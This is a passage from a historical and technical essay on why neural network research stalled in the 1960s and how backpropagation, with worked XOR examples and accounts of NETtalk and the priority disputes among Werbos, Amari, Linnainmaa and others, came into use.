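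Minsky gave two accounts of the book's effect. In a 1981 profile in *The New Yorker*, he said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". In 1989 he told Olazaran that people were already getting worried by 1965, and that the perceptron project was "really dead" by the time SRI took up LISP and Shakey. The chronology at Stanford and SRI supports his second account.

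The book probably did more to discourage people who might have entered the field later. H. D. Block's 1970 review was the main reply from Rosenblatt's side. Block pointed out that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either. Nobody can look at a newspaper photograph and tell whether it contains an odd or even number of dots, so a model of human perception need not be able to do so. This is a fair defence of perceptrons as brain models, but it does little to defend their use as practical machines. Block also called the simple perceptron a "temporary handhold" on the way to networks with several layers and feedback. That argument depended on future results, because he had no efficient training rule to offer.

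Stephen Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975 and worked on neural networks throughout, later wrote of the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's hostility. Papert blamed the culture of AI instead. Grossberg and Papert were both parties to the dispute, and neither gives figures for rejected grants or discouraged students. The hostility could plausibly have affected neural network research in the 1970s, but the size of any effect is unknown.

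### Funding

Funding for the two approaches differed greatly. The National Research Council reports that Project MAC, an ARPA-funded computing project at MIT, had a budget of $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it, or roughly $770,000, on AI. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, told Olazaran that ONR had funds at the level of $40,000 or $50,000. MIT's AI researchers thus received at least 15 times as much as a project funded at that level.

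O'Brien remembered Rosenblatt's finances differently, saying at a tribute in July 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until "only a few years ago". The figures may be compatible if Denicoff meant a single typical grant and O'Brien meant the total from several agencies, including money for the work on rats. O'Brien blamed the loss on the Mansfield amendment to the 1970 Pentagon budget, which required Pentagon-funded research to have direct military relevance. But Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the 1969 book, and therefore before the amendment. Growth in American science funding had slowed from about 1965, and Denicoff said that Rosenblatt was not offering funders a large practical benefit.

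Lack of money limited what Rosenblatt could build, but more money might not have solved his problems. Yovits, a former funder with some reason to defend his agency's choices, thought that a large machine "would have been pointless" with the technology of the time. At SRI, money ran out just as progress slowed, so it is hard to say which caused the other. Widrow explained his own move by his frustration with neural networks and his success with antennas, and did not attribute it to a loss of funds.

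### Computing power and the appeal of symbolic AI

Early neural networks often ran on special hardware, such as the motors of the Mark I. Dobson and Mosteirin point out that such machines were expensive and slow to build, while general-purpose digital computers were easier to program and improving rapidly. This favoured symbolic AI, whose researchers had written programs for those computers from the beginning. Olazaran adds that the ARPA-funded laboratories at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford monopolised access to computing resources.

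Computers were already fast enough to test a new training rule on small problems, so their speed does not explain why nobody at these laboratories found a good one. The XOR network that Papert later mocked needed 2,232 presentations, or about 220,000 operations at around 100 arithmetic operations per presentation. The IBM 704 that Rosenblatt had used in the 1950s could perform several thousand per second, so it could have trained the network in about a minute. Computing power would still have severely limited the size of trained networks, and so their practical value.

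SRI turned to symbolic AI because Roberts's program and LISP attracted its researchers while Minos was stalling. The appeal of symbolic AI does not explain Widrow's choice, because he moved into signal processing and kept using a learning rule from neural networks.

### Olazaran's account of the "official history"

Olazaran interprets the episode with ideas from the sociology of science. Scientists can in principle always interpret a result in more than one way, which sociologists call interpretative flexibility. In this view, a controversy closes when one side has so much support, money and equipment that the other can no longer compete. Later generations then assume that the winners' interpretation was the only one the evidence allowed.

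According to the accepted history, Rosenblatt made exaggerated claims, and Minsky and Papert then proved neural networks were a dead end. In a 1996 paper, Olazaran attributes this official account to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own authority and its own way of allocating resources.

Several facts support him. The book's theorems applied only to networks with one trained layer, and Rosenblatt had openly listed the perceptron's limits. Supporters of symbolic AI exaggerated too. According to Technology's Stories, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, made bold promises that helped persuade ARPA to fund the subject at unprecedented levels. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, but Rosen remembered the article, which featured Shakey,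 as useful publicity. Exaggerated claims alone therefore cannot explain why neural networks lost support while symbolic AI gained it.

Olazaran's general theory is harder to accept. He argues that a controversy determines which side is technically superior, so superiority cannot cause the outcome. This rules out in advance the explanation his own interviewees gave. Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson had worked on the losing side, and all three said they could not train the hidden layers. People could disagree about what the theorems in *Perceptrons* implied for larger networks, but reinterpreting the theorems would not have enabled anyone to train the second layer of Minos. Olazaran also counts the revival of the 1980s as evidence that the question had remained open to interpretation, but the revival followed the spread of a working training rule, so researchers may have been responding to new evidence.

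His account is most useful for explaining how people extended a judgment about one trained layer to neural networks in general, but it helps less in explaining why the Stanford and SRI groups left before that judgment was published.

### Research that continued elsewhere

Three American groups are a small sample. Minsky and Papert estimated that as many as a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, and research on other kinds of neural network never stopped. Widrow and Lehr list 1970s work by Grossberg in the United States and Christoph von der Malsburg in Germany, and also mention the models of Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland. In the Soviet Union, Alexey Ivakhnenko trained multilayer networks one layer at a time. *Historical Context and Timeline* records that Shun'ichi Amari in Japan proposed training multilayer networks by gradient descent in 1967, and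 that his work remained largely unknown in the West for a long time.

Neural network research therefore continued, contrary to the myth of a general halt, but much of the work that Widrow and Lehr list was about self-organisation, in which a network groups similar inputs without being given targets. Such a network has no output error to divide among its hidden units, so this work did not address the original problem. Amari and Ivakhnenko did train several layers towards known targets, but their results did not revive the American projects. Amari's proposal came a year or two after the Stanford and SRI groups had changed direction, when Widrow was publishing on antennas and Rosen's group was building a robot.

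## How backpropagation computes errors for hidden units

Backpropagation trains the kind of layered network that the Stanford and SRI groups could not, but it needs units with a smooth output instead of a step. Each unit puts its weighted sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. A small change in any weight then changes the network's output slightly, so the error has a slope for every weight, including those of hidden units. Backpropagation calculates these slopes with the chain rule, starting at the output and working back towards the inputs.

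### The sigmoid and its slope

Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used the logistic function,

f(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)),

where s is the unit's weighted sum and e is about 2.718. The output is 0.5 when the sum is 0, 0.88 when it is 2 and 0.12 when it is −2. It gets ever closer to 1 for large sums and to 0 for very negative ones, but reaching either would take infinitely large weights. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore usually set the targets at 0.9 and 0.1.

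If y is the unit's output, the slope of the curve is y × (1 − y). A computer that has already calculated the output can get the slope with just one subtraction and one multiplication. The slope is largest, at 0.25, when the output is 0.5, and it shrinks towards zero as the output approaches 0 or 1.

### From the output error to the hidden units

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit has a weighted sum u and an output h, and each output unit has a weighted sum s, an output y and a target t. The letter v stands for a weight from a hidden unit to an output unit. The error on one example is ½(y − t)², summed over the output units. The ½ is there only to cancel a 2 that appears in the slope.

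A unit's error signal is the slope of this error with respect to the unit's weighted sum. If the signal is positive, raising the sum would increase the error, so the sum should fall. If it is negative, the sum should rise. For each example, the method has four steps:

1. **Forward pass.** Calculate u and h = f(u) for each hidden unit, then s and y = f(s) for each output unit.
2. **Output error signals.** For each output unit, the error signal is (y − t) × f′(s), where f′ is the slope of the sigmoid.
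3. **Hidden error signals.** For each hidden unit, multiply the error signal of every output unit by the weight v that leads to it, and add up the results. The hidden unit's error signal is this total times f′(u).
4. **Weight changes.** Change each weight by −step size × error signal of the receiving unit × signal that the weight carries. That signal is an input for the hidden units' weights, h for the output units' weights and 1 for a bias.

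The rules of the 1960s lacked the third step, which can be derived by tracing a small change through the network. If u rises slightly, h rises by f′(u) times as much. Each output unit's sum then changes by v times the rise in h, and the error changes by that unit's error signal times the change in its sum. Adding these effects over all the output units gives the formula.

This sum also resolves a conflict that had troubled the Stanford group, where turning on a hidden unit corrects one output but makes another wrong. Backpropagation adds the helpful and harmful effects in proportion to their size, without needing a target for the hidden unit. The sign of the total gives the direction in which the unit's input sum should move.

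In a network with more hidden layers, the third step repeats, with each layer using the error signals of the layer after it.

For a single unit without a sigmoid, the output is the weighted sum and the slope is 1. The error signal is the weighted sum minus the target, so the fourth step becomes the LMS rule. Rumelhart and colleagues called their method the "generalized delta rule", after the delta rule, another name for LMS. Widrow and Lehr warn against relying too heavily on this similarity. A hidden unit has no correct value, so its error signal does not measure how far the unit is from one. Training aims to reduce the error at the network's output, not the error signals.

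### The XOR network with sigmoids

The XOR network with one mistake shows the method at work. With threshold units, it was wrong only for the input (1, 1), where hidden unit B should have fired but its sum was 0.3 too low. Suppose sigmoids replace the steps and all the weights and biases stay the same. For (1, 1), with a target of 0, the calculation is:

- A's sum is 1.5, so its output is 0.818. B's sum is −0.3, so its output is 0.426.
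- The output unit's sum is 0.818 − 0.426 − 0.5 = −0.108, so the network's output is 0.473.
- The output error signal is 0.473 × 0.473 × 0.527 = 0.118, where the first factor is the output minus the target and the other two give the slope.
- A's error signal is 0.118 × 1 × 0.818 × 0.182 = 0.018.
- B's error signal is 0.118 × (−1) × 0.426 × 0.574 = −0.029.

The output is too high, so its error signal is positive and its sum should fall. A has a positive weight to the output unit and raises the output, so A's error signal is also positive and its sum should fall. B has a negative weight and lowers the output, so its error signal is negative and its sum should rise, which moves B towards firing. In the threshold network, multiplying the same factors gave zero.

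B's signal is also stronger than A's, although their outgoing weights are equally large. B's sum of −0.3 lies on the steep middle part of the sigmoid, while A's sum of 1.5 lies where the curve is flatter. The MADALINE rules favoured hidden units with sums near zero for a similar reason, but they corrected only selected units, whereas backpropagation corrects every unit, each by a different amount.

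With a step size of 1, B's two weights rise from 1 to 1.029 and its bias from −2.3 to −2.271. A's weights fall to 0.982 and its bias to −0.518. The output unit's weights and bias also change, and together these corrections lower the output for (1, 1) from 0.473 to 0.412.

Correcting the answer for (1, 1) alone could worsen the answers for the other patterns, so gradient descent adds up the slopes for all four.

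| Input | Target | Network's output | Output error signal | A's error signal | B's error signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.447 | 0.110 | 0.026 | −0.009 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.477 | −0.130 | −0.031 | 0.022 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.477 | −0.130 | −0.031 | 0.022 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.473 | 0.118 | 0.018 | −0.029 |

The first input is 1 only for (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the slope for its weight to B is the sum of B's signals in those two cases, 0.022 − 0.029 = −0.007, and the weight rises. The same holds for B's other input weight. The slope for B's bias is the sum of all four signals, about 0.006, so the bias falls. Together, these changes raise B's sum for (1, 1) and lower it for (0, 0), which makes B a better detector of AND. A's weights and bias all rise, which strengthens its response to (0, 1) and (1, 0).

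The network is still far from a solution. All four outputs are just below 0.5 because, with weights this small, a sigmoid gives values near 0.5 where a step function would give 0 or 1. Training has to make the weights larger as well as adjust their relative sizes.

### What the backward pass saves

We could also find these slopes without the chain rule, by changing one weight at a time and measuring the effect on the error. If B's first weight rises from 1 to 1.01, the error for (1, 1) falls from 0.11188 to 0.11159. Dividing the change by 0.01 gives a slope of −0.029, which matches the calculated value. In the threshold network, raising this weight to 1.1 had no effect. The sigmoid is therefore enough to make gradient descent possible, and backpropagation reduces the computation required.

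The XOR network has nine weights, counting the biases. Measuring all the slopes for one pattern takes ten forward passes, one with the original weights and one for each altered weight. Backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which take about the same amount of computation, according to Rumelhart and colleagues. The advantage grows with the size of the network. Doubling the number of weights doubles both the number of measurements and the work in each, so the total work quadruples, whereas the work for backpropagation only doubles.

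Backpropagation saves computation by reusing intermediate results. It uses the output error signal of 0.118 for the output unit's three weights and for both hidden units, and B's signal of −0.029 for all three of B's weights. Separate measurements in effect recalculate these shared factors for every weight.

### MADALINE Rule III

An intermediate method, MADALINE Rule III, measures one slope per unit instead of one per weight. David Andes of the US Naval Weapons Center at China Lake created it in 1988 by substituting sigmoid units for the threshold units in MADALINE Rule II, which tests hidden units by flipping their outputs. Rule III adds a small disturbance to a unit's weighted sum and measures the change in the network's error. Dividing that change by the disturbance estimates the unit's error signal, and multiplying the error signal by the unit's inputs gives the slopes for its weights.

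Adding 0.01 to B's sum for (1, 1) gives an estimate of −0.029, which agrees with backpropagation to three decimal places. Adding 1 instead gives −0.026, because the sigmoid's slope changes noticeably over that distance. The estimate approaches the exact value as the disturbance shrinks. According to Widrow and Lehr, Widrow and his students were the first to recognise that the two methods are mathematically equivalent in this sense.

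Rule III needs one measurement for each unit plus one without a disturbance, or four for the XOR network. On a digital computer it is slower than backpropagation, and the gap widens as networks grow. Its advantage is in analog circuits, where each unit's curve is slightly different and drifts. Backpropagation needs accurate values for these curves and their slopes, and Widrow and Lehr report that imperfections had caused trouble in practice. Rule III measures the slope of each unit's actual curve. It also needs no wiring to carry error signals backwards. By 1990 a commercial analog chip used a method based mainly on this rule.

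The Stanford group's practice of testing hidden units by trial could have led to a slow but working form of gradient descent if anyone had put sigmoids into a MADALINE in 1962. Widrow and Lehr write that backpropagation never occurred to neural network researchers in the 1960s, largely because they worked almost exclusively with hard thresholds.

### XOR, parity and symmetry

The best-known early tests come from two publications by the same team, the 1985 report and a short letter to *Nature*, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). The table gives one successful run for each of five tasks. A sweep is one presentation of every training example.

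| Task | Input units | Hidden units | Sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2 | 1, plus direct connections from inputs to output | 558 |
| Parity of four inputs | 4 | 4 | 2,825 |
| Symmetry of six inputs | 6 | 2 | 1,425 |
| Adding two 2-bit numbers | 4 | 3 | 3,020 |
| Family trees | 36 | 30, in three layers | 1,500 |

All the networks started with small random weights so that their hidden units could develop differently. The experimenters also sped up learning with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous weight change, often 0.9, to each new one. In a long, narrow valley of the error surface, ordinary gradient descent tends to jump from side to side. With momentum, these sideways movements largely cancel while movement along the valley builds up.

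Papert later mocked the XOR run for its slowness, but the number of sweeps depends heavily on the settings. Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, found that the average number of presentations fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32. With eight hidden units, the average fell from about 450 at a step size of 0.1 to 68 at 0.75, and larger steps made learning unstable.

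Rumelhart and colleagues chose parity because Minsky and Papert had emphasized it so heavily, and trained networks on patterns of up to eight inputs. With four inputs, the hidden units learned to count how many inputs were off. This was essentially the construction that Minsky and Papert had described for Gamba machines, except that theirs counted the inputs that were on. Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of this solution before the network found it.

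In the symmetry task, the network must determine whether a row of six inputs reads the same in both directions. In the run reported in the *Nature* letter, one hidden unit learned the weights 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Inputs in mirror-image positions have opposite weights, so a symmetrical pattern adds up to zero, and a negative bias keeps the unit off. The sizes of the weights are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, so every asymmetrical pattern gives a nonzero sum. The pattern 100010, for instance, gives 14.2 + 3.6 = 17.8 and switches the unit on. The other hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed and detects the patterns whose sums are negative. The output signals symmetry unless one of the hidden units switches it off.

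The 1985 report also covers a task closer to Rosenblatt's pictures, which was to tell a T from a C in any position and in four orientations. Minsky and Papert had shown that this task has order three, since the two shapes contain the same distances between pairs of squares. Each hidden unit received input from a 3 × 3 patch of the picture, and the experimenters kept the weights of all the hidden units the same by adding up their corrections and applying the total to each. Unlike in a simple perceptron, whatever the network learned in one place applied everywhere. The network learned the task in 5,000 to 10,000 presentations of the eight patterns.

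In the XOR, parity, symmetry and addition runs, the training set included every possible input. These runs show that gradient descent can find suitable hidden units, but they cannot test whether a network gives correct answers for new inputs.

### Family trees

The family-tree experiment did include such a test. The task used two trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and the same structure. Together the trees contain 104 facts, such as "Colin has aunt Jennifer", built from 12 relationships. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to name the relative. Colin has two aunts, so two output units had to be on for his aunts.

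In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) explains that each person had a separate input unit, so the input code made every pair of people equally similar. Earlier demonstrations of sensible generalisation had often relied on the experimenter to choose similar codes for similar things, whereas this network had to learn which people were similar.

The 24 units for people fed a group of six hidden units, too few for each person to have a separate one. The 12 units for relationships fed another six. Both groups fed a layer of 12 units, which fed a layer of six, which fed 24 output units, one for each person. The network had four trained layers, twice as many as Widrow's group had failed to train.

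After training for 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 facts, the network also answered the other four correctly. One of the six hidden units for people mainly distinguished English from Italian, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these features was explicit in the input or output codes. Most of the six units ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same code as the matching Italian. As a result, facts the network learned about one family carried over to the other.

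Four test facts are very few, and generalisation was unusually easy because the two trees had the same structure. The more convincing result is that the hidden units learned to represent useful features of the people from error signals sent back from the output, even though the training examples gave no targets for those units.

### NETtalk

NETtalk applied backpropagation to a task with real data, converting English spelling into speech sounds. English is hard to pronounce by rule because similar spellings can sound different, as in "have" and "gave". Commercial systems such as DECtalk combined hand-written rules with a large table of common and irregular words. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, gave NETtalk neither the rules nor the table.

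The network looked at seven letters at a time and had to give the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, for the letters, punctuation and word boundaries, making 203 in all. The standard version had 80 hidden units and 26 output units. The output units described features of the sound, such as stress and tongue position. The network had 18,629 weights, including the biases.

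One training set contained 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech. After 50 passes, the network chose the right sound for 95% of the letters. On the next 439 words from the same child, without further training, it got 78% right. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg played the output through DECtalk's speech synthesiser during training, it sounded like babbling at first, then like separate word-like sounds, and was understandable after ten passes.

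These percentages are for individual sounds, not words. If errors were independent, 95% accuracy would mean that only about 77% of five-sound words were entirely right, and 78% accuracy would mean about 29%.

A comparison on the 1,000 most common English words measured what the hidden layer contributed:

| Network | Correct sounds on the training words |
|---|---|
| No hidden units | 82% |
| 120 hidden units | 98% |

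A single trained layer could therefore do much of the task, but adding hidden units cut the errors from 18% to 2%. Without further training, the larger network got 77% of the sounds right in a dictionary of 20,012 words, and five training passes through the dictionary raised this to 90%. It could not have memorised the dictionary. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the standard network's weights held about 80,000 bits of information, compared with nearly 2,000,000 for the dictionary.

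On a VAX minicomputer, a NETtalk network with 10,000 weights could learn about two letters per second. If the forward pass took half of the time spent on each letter, measuring the error's slope for each weight separately, without a backward pass, would have taken about 40 minutes per letter.

### False minima and saturated units

The LMS error surface is shaped like a bowl, and gradient descent leads to the bottom. Networks with hidden sigmoid units have more complicated error surfaces, and training can end in a local minimum, a point where every small change to the weights increases the error although better weights exist elsewhere. Even a single sigmoid unit can have this problem. Sontag and Sussmann, in *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, constructed 125 training examples on which the squared error of a unit with four weights and a bias has such a minimum.

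Rumelhart and colleagues considered local minima rare in practice. In hundreds of XOR runs, they found only two failures. Both networks had two hidden units and ended with an output of 0.5 for two of the four patterns, and one was still there after 6,587 sweeps. Even these two may not have been stuck in true local minima, since Hamey later proved in *XOR has no local minima* that the XOR error surface has none. They may instead have been on a nearly flat part of the surface. Coetzee and Stonick found in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem* that small networks have far more saddle points than local minima. At a saddle point the slope is zero, but the error still falls in some direction, so training can slow almost to a halt without being permanently trapped.

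Binary addition was a more serious exception. A network with two hidden units, one of which could send its output to the other, failed about half the time. A solution requires the first unit to detect the carry from the right-hand column and pass it to the second. If the second unit began detecting the carry early in training, the first could not receive it, and the network typically gave 4 as the sum of 3 and 3. Adding one hidden unit solved the problem. In their *Nature* letter, Rumelhart and colleagues reported that they had encountered poor local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. They suggested that extra connections add dimensions to the error surface, which provide ways around the barriers that create these minima.

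Saturated units, whose outputs are very close to 0 or 1, let little of the error signal through because the logistic function is almost flat there. If the target is 0, an output unit at 0.473 has an error signal of 0.118, but one at 0.99, which is further from the target, has a signal of only 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. Rumelhart and colleagues thought learning was more stable because units that are not yet firmly on or off change most. But a unit that saturates on the wrong side can take a very long time to recover. The slope of the logistic function is also never more than ¼, so error signals tend to shrink at each layer on the way back unless large weights compensate.

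The *Nature* letter says that backpropagation, in its form at the time, was not a plausible model of how brains learn, which had been Rosenblatt's main interest.

### The answer to Minsky and Papert

In 1969 Minsky and Papert suggested two ways to settle whether multilayer machines were worth studying: finding a powerful convergence theorem, or finding a profound reason why no interesting learning theorem existed. Rumelhart and colleagues offered neither and admitted that they could not guarantee a solution for every solvable problem, but they wrote that their method "leads to solutions in virtually every case" and that this answered the challenge.

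This claim was a strong reply to the judgment that the extension to several layers was "sterile". The networks had solved parity, the book's standard example of a hard problem, and had found useful hidden units that nobody had designed. But the claim went beyond the evidence of 1985 when applied to large problems. The largest parity task had eight inputs, the smallest network for addition had failed about half the time, and Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet tried the method on many very complex problems. NETtalk, two years later, was still small, but it had thousands of weights and irregular data, and its hidden layer clearly improved the result.

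## How backpropagation and smooth units came into use

Before Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made backpropagation famous in 1986, some researchers had derived it and others had trained hidden units with smooth outputs. Arguments about who invented the method often treat four achievements as one.

| Achievement | Main work |
|---|---|
| Calculating slopes backwards through a chain of stages | Henry Kelley (1960), Arthur Bryson (1961) and Stuart Dreyfus (1962), in control theory |
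| Doing this efficiently for any calculation made of differentiable steps | Seppo Linnainmaa (1970), in numerical analysis |
| Using the calculation to train neural networks | Paul Werbos (1971 to 1982), David Parker (1982 to 1985), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1982 to 1985) |
| Showing that hidden units trained this way learn useful features | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985 and 1986) |

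Alexey Ivakhnenko and Shun'ichi Amari do not fit into this table, because they trained hidden layers in the 1960s by other means.

### The backward calculation in control theory

Control theory deals with problems such as steering a rocket. The rocket's final position depends on its thrust at every earlier moment, so an engineer needs to know how a small change in thrust at each moment would alter that position. In *Who invented backpropagation?*, Schmidhuber (2014) lists Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus among the people who applied gradient descent to such systems in the early 1960s.

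Suppose a vehicle keeps half its speed each second and gains whatever amount its engine is set to add. If it starts at rest and the engine adds 1 in each of three seconds, its speed is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. If the target for the final speed is 2 and the error is half the squared difference, the slope of the error with respect to the final speed is 1.75 − 2 = −0.25. The slope with respect to the last engine setting is also −0.25. The setting before it has half the effect on the final speed, so its slope is −0.125, and the slope for the first setting is −0.0625. A single pass backward from the last second gives all three slopes. Moving each setting against its slope, with a step size of 0.5, raises the final speed to 1.914.

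The backward pass of backpropagation is the same calculation, with layers in place of seconds and weights in place of engine settings. Control theorists could use it without first replacing a step function, because speeds and positions already vary smoothly.

Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, points out two limits of the control methods. These methods passed slopes only from each stage to the one before, so they did not cover direct links that skip a stage, such as those in the 1985 XOR network with one hidden unit. They also did just as much work when most of the possible links were missing. If each of 100 quantities depends on only ten of the 100 in the previous stage, multiplying by the full table of slopes takes 10,000 multiplications, although only 1,000 are needed.

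### Linnainmaa's general method

Linnainmaa removed both limits in a master's thesis on rounding errors, written in Finnish at the University of Helsinki. A computer rounds each intermediate result, and this changes the final answer by the rounding error times the slope of the answer with respect to that result. In (2 + 3) × 10, for example, an error of 0.01 in the sum becomes an error of 0.1 in the answer. A calculation with a million steps has a million such slopes, and a backward pass finds them all with only a few times as much computation as the calculation itself.

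The thesis did not apply the method to neural networks. A paper in English followed in 1976, but neural network researchers rarely cited the thesis before the 2010s. Programmers now call the method the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, and the standard software for training neural networks depends on it.

Widrow and Lehr remark in a footnote that the idea of sending errors backwards through nonlinear systems existed in the calculus of variations centuries before Werbos. Schmidhuber rejects the similar claim that backpropagation is just the chain rule, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676, because backpropagation is an efficient way to apply that rule and many other ways are inefficient.

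### Ivakhnenko and Lapa: a target for every unit

In Ukraine in 1965, Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa avoided the need for an error signal by training each hidden unit directly on the network's final target. Their units computed polynomials instead of thresholds. Ivakhnenko (1971), in *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems*, describes building up a complicated polynomial in a layered network similar to a perceptron. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

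1. For each pair of inputs, fit a small polynomial, such as a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁x₂, to the final target by least squares.
2. Test these units on examples that were not used for fitting, keep the best and discard the rest.
3. Use the outputs of the remaining units as the inputs to a new layer, and repeat until the accuracy stops improving.

A single unit of this kind can compute XOR, as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. According to Schmidhuber, Ivakhnenko had a network with eight layers by 1971, and people were still using the method after 2000, especially in Eastern Europe.

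Fitting hidden units to the final target cannot produce a feature that helps only in combination with something else. For example, a network could compute the parity of three inputs by taking the XOR of two inputs and then the XOR of that result with the third. But whatever values x₁ and x₂ have, the target is 1 for one value of x₃ and 0 for the other. If all eight patterns are equally common, the best fit for every pair of inputs is therefore the constant 0.5, and the first layer passes on nothing useful. Backpropagation can produce features like the first XOR because a hidden unit's error signal depends on how the later layers use its output.

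### Amari: gradient descent with "analog neurons"

Amari, who finished his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 1963, began studying the perceptron at Kyushu University with a group of young researchers. In the Science Portal interview *Japan's Top Researcher in Neural Networks*, he recalls that artificial neurons were then either on or off, but his group imagined an "analog neuron" that could take in and put out any value. With such neurons, a slight change to any connection, in the middle of the network or at the end, would slightly change the answer, and differentiation would show which changes brought it closer to the target. In a Japanese article published by the instrument maker HORIBA, Amari also says that there was no good way to train middle layers because neurons had only two values.

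Amari used stochastic gradient descent, which corrects the weights after each randomly drawn example instead of averaging over all of them. LMS does this for a single unit. His 1967 paper, "A Theory of Adaptive Pattern Classifiers", analyses how quickly and accurately such a rule learns, including when the classes overlap, and extends the theory from linear boundaries to more general ones. The paper is mainly theoretical, but Amari and his student Saito tested the method in a simulation. Schmidhuber describes the simulated network as having five layers of units and two trained layers. It learned to separate classes that were not linearly separable.

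Amari told Science Portal that the idea published in 1986 was "exactly the same" as his. That is fair for gradient descent through smooth hidden units. But gradient descent specifies only how to use the slopes, and backpropagation is an efficient way to calculate them. Even Schmidhuber, who has campaigned for Amari to receive more credit, considers backpropagation generally the more efficient method.

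### Werbos and the one-or-zero neuron

Most of what is known about Werbos's discovery comes from an interview he gave in 1993, about 20 years after the events. He said he got the idea by turning Freud's theory of psychic energy into mathematics. In Werbos's reading of Freud, if A causes B, an emotional charge on B flows back to A in proportion to the charge and to the strength of the connection from A to B. Backpropagation likewise passes error signals back in proportion to the weights.

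Around 1971 Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, offered to present the method as a course project. His committee included Yu-Chi Ho, who had written a standard book on optimal control with Bryson. By Werbos's account, the committee doubted that the method would work, asked him to prove some theorems first, and told him to find a faculty patron.

Werbos approached Minsky, among others. He explained that the key to training several layers was to use differentiable units, and he had a biological argument for them. Recordings in a neurophysiology textbook showed neurons firing in volleys, and the strength of a volley can vary continuously even though each impulse is all-or-none. As Werbos remembered it, Minsky answered that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator" and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise.

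Minsky gave different reasons when Olazaran asked him about backpropagation. He remembered that Werbos had thought of it, but called the idea trivial. He said he had not considered it practical because it converged slowly and such methods usually got stuck at a local minimum. In both accounts, Minsky knew of the idea and was not impressed. Werbos's account is the only evidence that the all-or-none neuron was the reason.

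Werbos then wrote a simplified version in which the units' output rose in straight-line segments instead of along a sigmoid curve. The committee now accepted that it would work but found it too simple for a Harvard thesis. The political scientist Karl Deutsch sponsored him on the condition that he apply the method to a respectable problem. Werbos used the backward calculation to fit a statistical model that forecast nationalism and political assimilation, and received his doctorate in 1974.

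Werbos's priority depends on what one counts. Widrow and Lehr date the training algorithm to 1971 and its first publication to his 1974 thesis, but the application in that thesis was not a neural network. A 1978 article mentioned the method, but the appendix explaining it had been cut for lack of space. Schmidhuber credits Werbos with proposing it for neural networks in a 1982 paper. If Werbos remembered correctly, he had the whole idea 11 years before he could publish it in that form. In 1995 the engineering society IEEE gave him an award for discovering backpropagation.

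Parker found backpropagation independently in 1982 and described it in an MIT report in 1985. In the same year, Yann Le Cun published a related method in French that sent desired outputs instead of slopes back through the network.

### Rumelhart, Hinton and the return to backpropagation

Rumelhart arrived at backpropagation in 1982 through Widrow and Hoff's rule. He knew that Rosenblatt had tried to send errors back through a network, but thought Rosenblatt had lacked a principled way of doing it. Rumelhart recalled that he and his colleagues first pretended the units were linear, worked out how to train them, and then replaced them with sigmoid units.

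Hinton was not persuaded. He raised Rosenblatt's objection about hidden units that start out identical, and he also expected the method to get stuck in local minima. He instead developed the Boltzmann machine with Terrence Sejnowski. Its units are still on or off, but they switch at random, with probabilities that depend on their weighted sums. It has its own gradient rule, but each correction requires long simulations to estimate the necessary averages, and Hinton found that noise overwhelmed the results. Sejnowski tried backpropagation on the side and found it about ten times faster.

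After more than a year of trying to improve Boltzmann machines, Hinton went back to backpropagation. None of his students would program it, because they thought that real neurons could send each other only bits, not real numbers, so he wrote the program himself over a weekend. His first test had eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, and the network had to switch on the output that matched the active input. Hinton expected the hidden units to form the eight possible three-bit codes, as they did in a Boltzmann machine. When he did not find the weights he expected, he thought the method had failed, but then he looked at the error and saw that it was zero.

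The experiments with XOR, symmetry and family trees that followed added little to the mathematics, but they gave people a reason to use it. Widrow and Lehr attribute the success of Rumelhart and his colleagues largely to the clear framework in which they presented their ideas.

### Why it took so long

Werbos's work on backpropagation at Harvard came more than ten years after the first ADALINE, and another 15 years passed before most neural network researchers took up the method. The usual explanations do not apply equally to both delays.

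The habit of using all-or-none units, which Widrow and Lehr blamed in 1990, is the best explanation for the first. Amari and Werbos each had to deliberately give up the standard neuron, and Widrow later said that in the 1960s his group "would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. But Rosenblatt's 1962 book did discuss perceptrons with continuous outputs, and it extended the convergence theorem to some of them. He did not use gradient descent, so he had little reason to care about the slopes of those outputs. Widrow used gradient descent but kept the thresholds in his hidden units.

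The habit also continued after the discovery, as the reaction of Hinton's students shows. By then the argument for it was about biology, which should have carried little weight for an engineer who wanted a working classifier.

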